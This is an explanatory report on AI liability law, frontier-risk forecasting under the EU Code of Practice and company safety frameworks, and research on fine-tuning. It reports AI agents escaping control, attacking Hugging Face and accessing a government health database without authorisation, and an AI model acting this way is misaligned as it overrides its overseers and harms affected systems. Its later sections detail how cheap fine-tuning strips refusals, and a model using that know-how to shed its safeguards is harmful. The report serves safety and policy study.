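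The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the conduct alongside the casualty threshold as if any one item were enough.

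This definition is much narrower than the EU's. If a shared fault made the security assistant shut down four thousand networks, the damage might exceed $1 billion, but the malfunction might not count as a cyberattack. If a criminal gang retrained the same model and directed its attacks, those attacks might also fall outside the definition, because humans would be overseeing the model's conduct. An assistant that broke into other networks without human direction would fit the definition most clearly.

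SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold because of its post-training, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so the security firm, which adds 6 × 10^20 operations to someone else's model, almost certainly isn't one. The EU has a separate compute threshold for modifiers.

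When a frontier developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish a framework that includes how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore has considerable freedom to set its own criteria, but it must then follow them. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

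*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government the power to check them. The legislature also made SB 53's duties additional to those under other laws, so a developer that has published everything SB 53 requires can still be negligent.

The rules are likely to become stricter. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California has also adopted a framework for independent audits of AI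 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act originally had a more demanding test. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the 2025 bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could foresee that someone would use its model for hacking and still argue that a particular attack was not a probable consequence of releasing it.

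Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten Act follows SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk, so the "probable consequence" test seems to have been dropped. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the Act's start date as 1 January 2027.

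Colorado went furthest in using foreseeability to decide when a changed system needed new scrutiny. Its 2024 AI Act defined an intentional and substantial modification as a deliberate change that "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Suppose a lender fine-tuned a model on its past loan decisions, which had disfavoured applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Even if the training used very little compute, the new risk would be easy to foresee, and the lender would have taken on a developer's duties under the Act.

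The EU's Product Liability Directive has nearly the reverse test, because under its general rule a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it. Colorado's definition suits fine-tuning better than a compute threshold does, because it depends on the change in risk. But a firm has to do some of the risk assessment before it can tell whether the law requires one.

That definition will never be in force for a court to interpret. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 Act will never take effect. Some compliance guides were slow to update, and in July AI Law Tracker still listed the old Act with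 a start date of January 2027.

The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and education. It drops both the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit could delay it. In October the state's draft rules still kept the January date, and Crenshaw (2026) complained about this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

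Congress has not overridden any of these laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If it passed in that form, it would most clearly override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Negligence law would be more likely to survive, because it applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI.

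### Harm to chatbot users

The most informative ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. She accepted that the company could owe a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

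The ruling has limited weight. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design. In its answer that November, the company blamed the death partly on misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". This defence is weaker for later deaths, because in August 2025 OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

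Users and families filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025 (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Florida has also sued. Its Attorney General alleges that the company pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" and, according to the privacy group EPIC, wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. California now lets children harmed by companion chatbots, or their parents, sue over violations of a new child-safety law, WilmerHale reports.

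### The November 2026 suits

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

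These statements make it hard for the companies to call catastrophe unimaginable, but they are weak evidence about any particular model. Amodei's figure concerns the future of AI as a whole, and lawyers draft the risk warnings in securities filings broadly to protect companies from investors' claims. The incidents in the same complaint, such as an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, are more useful because they show what existing models have done.

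The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, not on negligence. Under that law, private plaintiffs can win an injunction but not damages. They must also have lost money or property themselves, which could be a serious obstacle for advocacy groups. No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

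Four days after the nonprofits filed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that the models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and they too are only allegations.

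OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This arguably helps the state show foreseeability, since a competent lab should expect a problem that every lab has identified. Common practice also doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

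### Whether documenting a risk creates liability

Companies have some reason to fear that a published risk assessment will become evidence against them. Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the company knew of the danger. Knowing about a danger can also increase the damages a company must pay. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy burned in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness before the car went on sale.

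Staying ignorant is a poor defence, however, because negligence also covers what a careful developer should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and ruled that they had a duty to test their products. An AI developer that never examined how fine-tuning on security data changes its model could lose on the same reasoning. Keeping test results private doesn't help much either, since a plaintiff can usually obtain them once a suit begins.

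A company's records probably hurt its defense most when they show that it identified a danger and then failed to act on it. Ford knew about the danger in the fuel system and sold the car anyway, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A developer that recorded a danger, added a sensible safeguard and tested whether it worked could use those records to show that it had taken reasonable care.

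SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, but they can still decide how specific to be. A vague framework gives a plaintiff less to quote and the attorney general fewer promises to enforce, so the law may encourage developers to write less than they know. Its ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, but would be hard to use against a developer whose statements are merely general.

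## How providers forecast risk before release

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must be more specific than one that only has to comply with California law. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework before a model goes on sale, and normally a report on the model by the day of release. Both must include forecasts. The public gets summaries at most, so outsiders can rarely check whether the forecasts were accurate.

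The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, uses the words "reasonably foresee" at only some steps of the process. When a provider collects evidence and estimates a risk, the Code requires its methods to be "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art". The foreseeability standard applies when the provider has to predict future developments, such as when its models will reach a more dangerous level.

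### Evidence and scenarios

Forecasting starts with what the Code calls model-independent information, meaning data or research that isn't about one particular model. Measure 3.1 suggests market analyses, incident databases, literature reviews, expert interviews, and forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The provider may choose among them, and how deeply it searches depends on the risk.

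This step matters legally because it largely determines what the provider can later claim not to have known. For the security assistant, the provider would quickly find two relevant events. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers. Both events show that a supplier with access to thousands of networks can spread an attack or a mistake to all of them, even without AI. A provider whose customers build security products on its model could hardly call that kind of spread unforeseeable.

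The provider then writes scenarios in which each risk might occur. Measure 2.2 lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains several examples. In one, an AI system finds a number of high-grade exploits and combines them into a worm that spreads through critical systems. In another, it maps a power grid's networks and attacks several substations at once, cutting off power to large populations for more than a week. METR gives the damage as "$X billion", and each developer fills in the figure.

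A scenario need not be likely, because the Code defines it as one in which the risk *might* materialise. Foreseeability matters for an exemption that lets a provider skip outside evaluation, among other things, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for it. A provider that is poor at foreseeing scenarios would qualify more easily. The word "reasonably" ought to prevent this if the AI Office takes it to mean what a competent provider would foresee. The provider also has to justify its use of the exemption in its report.

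### From a scenario to an estimate

Under Measure 3.3, risk modelling means working out the ways a scenario could happen. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Suppose the original provider is worried about criminals who obtain its model, train it on incident logs as the security firm did, and attack security suppliers in order to reach their clients. It might estimate (these figures are invented) that 20 capable groups will try this in a year and that each has a 30% chance of getting a version without working safeguards. A group with such a version might have a 10% chance of breaking into a supplier, and a break-in a 5% chance of reaching many hospitals or power companies before anyone stops it. The expected number of large incidents is then

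20 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.03 a year

which is roughly a 3% chance per year. If the next model raises the chance of a break-in from 10% to 40%, the expected number rises to 0.12. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows the provider where a safeguard would help. Halving the chance that criminals get an unprotected version, for example, halves the total.

It is much less reliable as a forecast. If all three probabilities were too high, or all too low, by up to a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.8 incidents a year. This may be why the Code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". However, no later event can prove "moderate" wrong, whereas someone can eventually check a range of 1–10% by collecting many such estimates and counting how often the harm occurred, which is the only way to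 check it.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The provider still has to decide how much risk is too much. METR cites one proposed limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. With the invented figures, the current model would be within that limit at 3%, but its successor would exceed it, since an expected 0.12 incidents a year means about an 11% chance of at least one.

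The Code relies mainly on risk tiers, which are levels of risk that call for set safeguards. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define the tiers by model capabilities, although it can add propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Capabilities are a practical measure because a provider can test them before release, when there are no attacks to count. METR's sample tier for cyber offence begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

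OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework for both the EU and California, sets out less exact tiers. A Tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small organisations do much more than they otherwise could, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

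The lack of a Tier 4 may already be a problem. Tier 3 closely matches the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that level. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a higher tier to satisfy Measure 4.1 and to have a tier left to forecast. METR's template includes a similar reminder for biological weapons, that a company whose models have reached the only tier has to define another.

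OpenAI has also published no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including manipulation, and lets providers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. Even if OpenAI is right about monitoring, it seems to fall short of Measure 4.1 on this risk, unless the full framework has tiers that the summary leaves out.

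A signatory must also leave a safety margin between the risk it has estimated and the most it would accept. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, safeguards that people get around, and mistakes in the assessment itself. One source of mistakes is poor elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capabilities during a test, and testers who give a model bad instructions or too little time will underestimate what it can do. Measure 4.1 also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a provider whose past assessments underestimated risk should widen its margin. The Code gives no figure for the margin or for any of these factors.

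An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, which meant roughly that tests should give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective computing power behind it that a dangerous model would have. In a 2024 review on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had used observation and rough estimates instead.

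OpenAI leaves a margin by treating the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach is easier to apply than a numerical buffer, but it gives less warning because doubt arises only once a model is already close to the threshold.

### Dates for the next tier

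Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act if it is reasonably foreseeable that a model's risks will "soon" become unacceptable. Besides adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, the signatory may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. The rule covers development as well as release, so it can apply to a model still in training.

The Code doesn't define "soon", but other measures provide some guidance. Signatories must describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, and must consider the next twelve months in regular reviews of their framework. A provider could hardly argue that a problem it expects within six months is too distant to count. The standard also concerns a judgement more than an event, since it must be foreseeable that an honest assessment would soon reach a different conclusion.

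OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, although it acted under its own policy. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in the then-unreleased Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the decision, so the decision was only partly a response to a forecast.

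For each risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the provider to estimate in its framework when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The standard therefore goes further than the definition of systemic risk, because it covers models that don't exist yet. A provider that has forecast such a model "probably by mid-2027" will find it hard to claim in August 2027 that it couldn't have foreseen it.

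METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Suppose the provider in the example thinks there is a 10% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within four months, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within twenty-four. If the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build, a provider that plans around the ten-month median will start at once and still have close to an even chance of reaching the tier before they are ready. It would do better to have an interim measure ready within four months, such as limiting the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. Percentiles also let others check a forecaster's record, because over many forecasts about eight in ten of the crossings should fall between the 10th and 90th percentile dates.

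A provider may base its dates partly on forecasts made with other companies. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, in which the Commission meets the companies that signed the Code, discussed how to do this. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the participants considered combining estimates from different companies into a view of the whole industry. The plan was still under discussion, and CADE's account of the July meeting has nothing further on it.

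Pooling would help a company that knows its own research well but can only guess at its rivals'. It would also raise awkward questions of method. Companies draw their tiers differently, so they would first have to agree on what they were forecasting. They would also have to decide whether they wanted the typical company's date or the first company's. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of crossing a tier within six months, the average would be 20%, but the chance that at least one of them crossed would be

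1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The real figure would be lower, because companies use similar methods and tend to advance together. Still, a government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know when the first company will reach it, while Measure 1.1 covers only each provider's own models. Pooling also cannot correct an error that all the companies share.

### When the case for release would fail

The report on each model must contain a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, similar to what engineers call a safety case. Measure 7.2 also requires the provider to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

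The original provider in the example might justify its release by arguing that the model refuses to plan attacks, can't get through a well-defended network unaided, and is connected to firewalls only by customers who keep a person in charge of approvals. Each of these could stop being true. A researcher might publish a cheap way to remove the refusals, a tester might get the model through a hardened network, or a large customer might let it change firewall rules without approval. The provider can foresee all three events at release, even if it can't estimate when they will happen, and people outside the safety team could recognise them. A condition such as "a significant change in the threat environment" would be much less useful, because staff could argue indefinitely over whether it had occurred.

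Providers normally have to update their report when one of the listed conditions is met. A longer list means more work later, so they have a reason to keep it short and general. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it documents such conditions, but the framework doesn't include any. The AI Office sees the full reports, so it could compare them and quickly spot a condition that one company left out but all its competitors listed.

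### How three companies look ahead

OpenAI's voluntary policy has two main capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. The policy therefore works best when OpenAI can predict during training that a model will reach Critical capability. With Astra, it had evidence only "over the past few days" before the announcement.

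Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. A model that reaches one receives a proportionate assessment and safeguards while it is still below the critical level, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

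Google DeepMind also runs early-warning evaluations. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* gave each of them an "alert threshold", set low enough to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind (2025) still described these evaluations as "core" when it revised the framework that September. The idea is sensible because it ties the gap between the threshold and the critical level to the time between tests, so a company that tests less often needs a lower threshold.

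Anthropic has gone furthest in letting a forecast count as crossing a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The doubling is measured against the fastest extended progress seen before AI contributed much to the work, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

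Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81. On those numbers, the old sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal pace and about five at the doubled one.

The word "expect" brings this threshold close to the legal standard. If a company declares such a threshold met because of progress it expects, it can't later argue that the acceleration was unforeseeable, even if its models at the time had shown no sign of it.

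Such a declaration could also lead to an outside review under Anthropic's own policy, which requires one whenever a risk report covers a model past this threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. It is unclear how the rule would apply if the expected doubling depended on models that Anthropic had not yet built.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed the policy's other thresholds. That would fit poorly with the Code's requirement of measurable tiers, but Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for California's SB 53, has its own tiers.

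Anthropic's policy also allows the company to go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must explicitly approve such a decision. The risk assessment then depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, which is harder to check than a test result. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

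### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can check the accuracy of the dates that providers give under Measure 1.1. The nearest public evidence comes from forecasts of benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, and it scored about 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, also underestimated progress on benchmarks. AI experts did too, but by somewhat less.

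These results are some evidence that providers should expect capabilities earlier than outside forecasters predict. They don't establish that forecasts of danger are too slow, because a high mathematics score doesn't show that a model can carry out a working cyberattack. The errors are also related, since one unexpectedly fast period would make almost every forecast from that time look slow. Still, expecting a tier too late is worse than expecting it too early, because the provider may release a dangerous model without safeguards rather than spend money on them before they are needed.

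Forecasts also start from judgements about present models. A company that is unsure which tier its current model is in will struggle to predict precisely when a model will reach the next one. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

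The design of a test affects how much warning it gives. Pass/fail tests give the same zero to a model that almost succeeded and one that never got started, so the results can show no trend to extend. In hacking tests, counting how many stages of an attack each model completes would give more warning. The cost of each run is also useful to know because, in a risk model like the one above, it affects how many groups can afford to try.

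Some capabilities do follow a trend steady enough to extend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, the horizon after t months will be

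27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

This gives growth of about 3.2-fold after six months, to about 86 hours, and about tenfold after a year, to roughly 270 hours.

The trend describes improvement across successive models. A model with a 27-hour horizon in November won't have an 86-hour horizon in May just because six months have passed, though new tools or further training might improve it. The formula is therefore suitable for the dates in Measure 1.1, which concern a provider's future models, but not for setting the safety margin of a model already on sale.

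If a provider set its next tier at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the formula would give a date a little over nine months away. The wait would be almost thirteen months if horizons doubled every five months instead, and between six and seven months if they doubled every two and a half. If the true horizon today were 54 hours, double the measured one, the date would be only one doubling, or 3.6 months, earlier. It would be a larger mistake to assume that long software tasks measure skill at hacking or biology, because those skills can improve at a different pace.

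The same arithmetic gives the level for an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's. A provider that tests its newest models every six months should expect the horizon to grow 3.2-fold between tests, so it would need to set the alert at about 50 hours for a tier at 160 hours. If it tested every three months, it could set the alert at about 90 hours. If METR's trend continues, the best public models will pass 50 hours in a little over three months.

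## How fine-tuning changes capabilities and safeguards

Forecasts of this kind concern models the provider trains itself. Once the security firm has fine-tuned one of them, the provider's test results may no longer apply to it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, change its behaviour on subjects far from the training data, bring out capabilities the original model already had, and add knowledge or skill it lacked. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, which affects what the provider ought to foresee.

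### What happens to the weights

Engineers also call a model's parameters its weights, since most of them are multipliers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, θ, and searches for a change, Δθ, that makes the answers in the new data more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising

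Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the desired answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. If the probability of one answer rises from 1% to 50%, its term falls from about 4.6 to 0.7. The sum covers only the new examples. If the firm trains on incident logs alone, nothing in the formula penalises a change that also makes the model answer requests it used to refuse.

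Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Many firms use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that methods of this type typically train less than 1% of the parameters. LoRA replaces a table of weights W, with d rows and k columns, by

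W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number such as 16. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Such a small addition can have a large effect because a refusal may depend on a narrow margin. As a simplification, suppose that a model can only refuse or comply, and that its internal score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by m. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

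p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The model refuses 99.3% of the time when the margin m is 5, but 27% of the time when m is −1. Training can cause this drop by lowering m alone, without changing what the model knows about the subject.

The direction of a fine-tune's change to the weights matters more than its size. In an exploratory test, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a fine-tune's change with two random changes of the same size in every part of the network. The fine-tune's change raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. One random change raised the rate by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3, both indistinguishable from no change. The fine-tune's effect was evidently more specific than general damage to the model.

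Such a change can take very little computing power. Some of the experiments below used 1,600 training examples on a model with 8 billion parameters. If each example had 200 tokens, training took about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly a billionth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Several of those runs turned a model that refused nearly every harmful request into one that answered at least a third of them.

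### Weaker refusals

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Training data | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% |
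| 10 harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic and passed every moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried, but fine-tuning on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3%.

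The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more for the security firm, which doesn't want to remove any safeguards. Both are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Training on them did less damage than training on harmful examples, but the customer would have had no reason to expect any. Malware was among the categories in which refusals consistently weakened most. Mixing 500 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

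Those models are now old. The most thorough recent study of ordinary fine-tuning is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the share of 288 harmful requests that each version answered. For 84 versions, that share was at least 10 percentage points higher than for the original model. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with two of the requests (0.7%). After LoRA training on ordinary instructions it complied with 34% to 59%, and after full fine-tuning with 54% to 84%.

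The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, except that OLMo-2-13B complied with 23 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests after training on mathematics. Results also varied by chance. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, and the results for the same combination differed by as much as 26 points.

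Qi and colleagues had suggested that a model might simply forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested a version of this idea by looking inside the models. On each original model they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity and separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version and measured the separation as

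d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / standard deviation

At the last word of the request, every fine-tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation, measured by d′, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. This suggests that fine-tuning had not removed the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests. The versions differed slightly later, at the last point before the answer begins, where those with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, against 87% for the rest.

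The fine-tuned models therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction seems to have less influence on what they do next. The second point is tentative because a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity may still work after a customer has fine-tuned the model, though probably less well on unfamiliar requests. When tested on requests from sources outside the probe's training data, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and ordinary requests.

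Not every study finds lasting damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four small models on five ordinary datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. The two models with 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they started, and the one with 4 billion ended safer. Only the smallest, with 1 billion, became less safe on average.

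The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Four of the five Canadian datasets consisted of questions with checkable answers, the type of data that Cao and colleagues also found mostly harmless. Training length may matter too, since their runs were fairly short.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a problem with the measurements. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous instructions. The automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter contains no instructions. Results also changed with the choice of test questions and with whether the judge was scoring compliance or harmful content. A reported safety loss of a few points could easily come from the test, but these problems can't explain an increase from 2 answered requests out of 288 to about 100.

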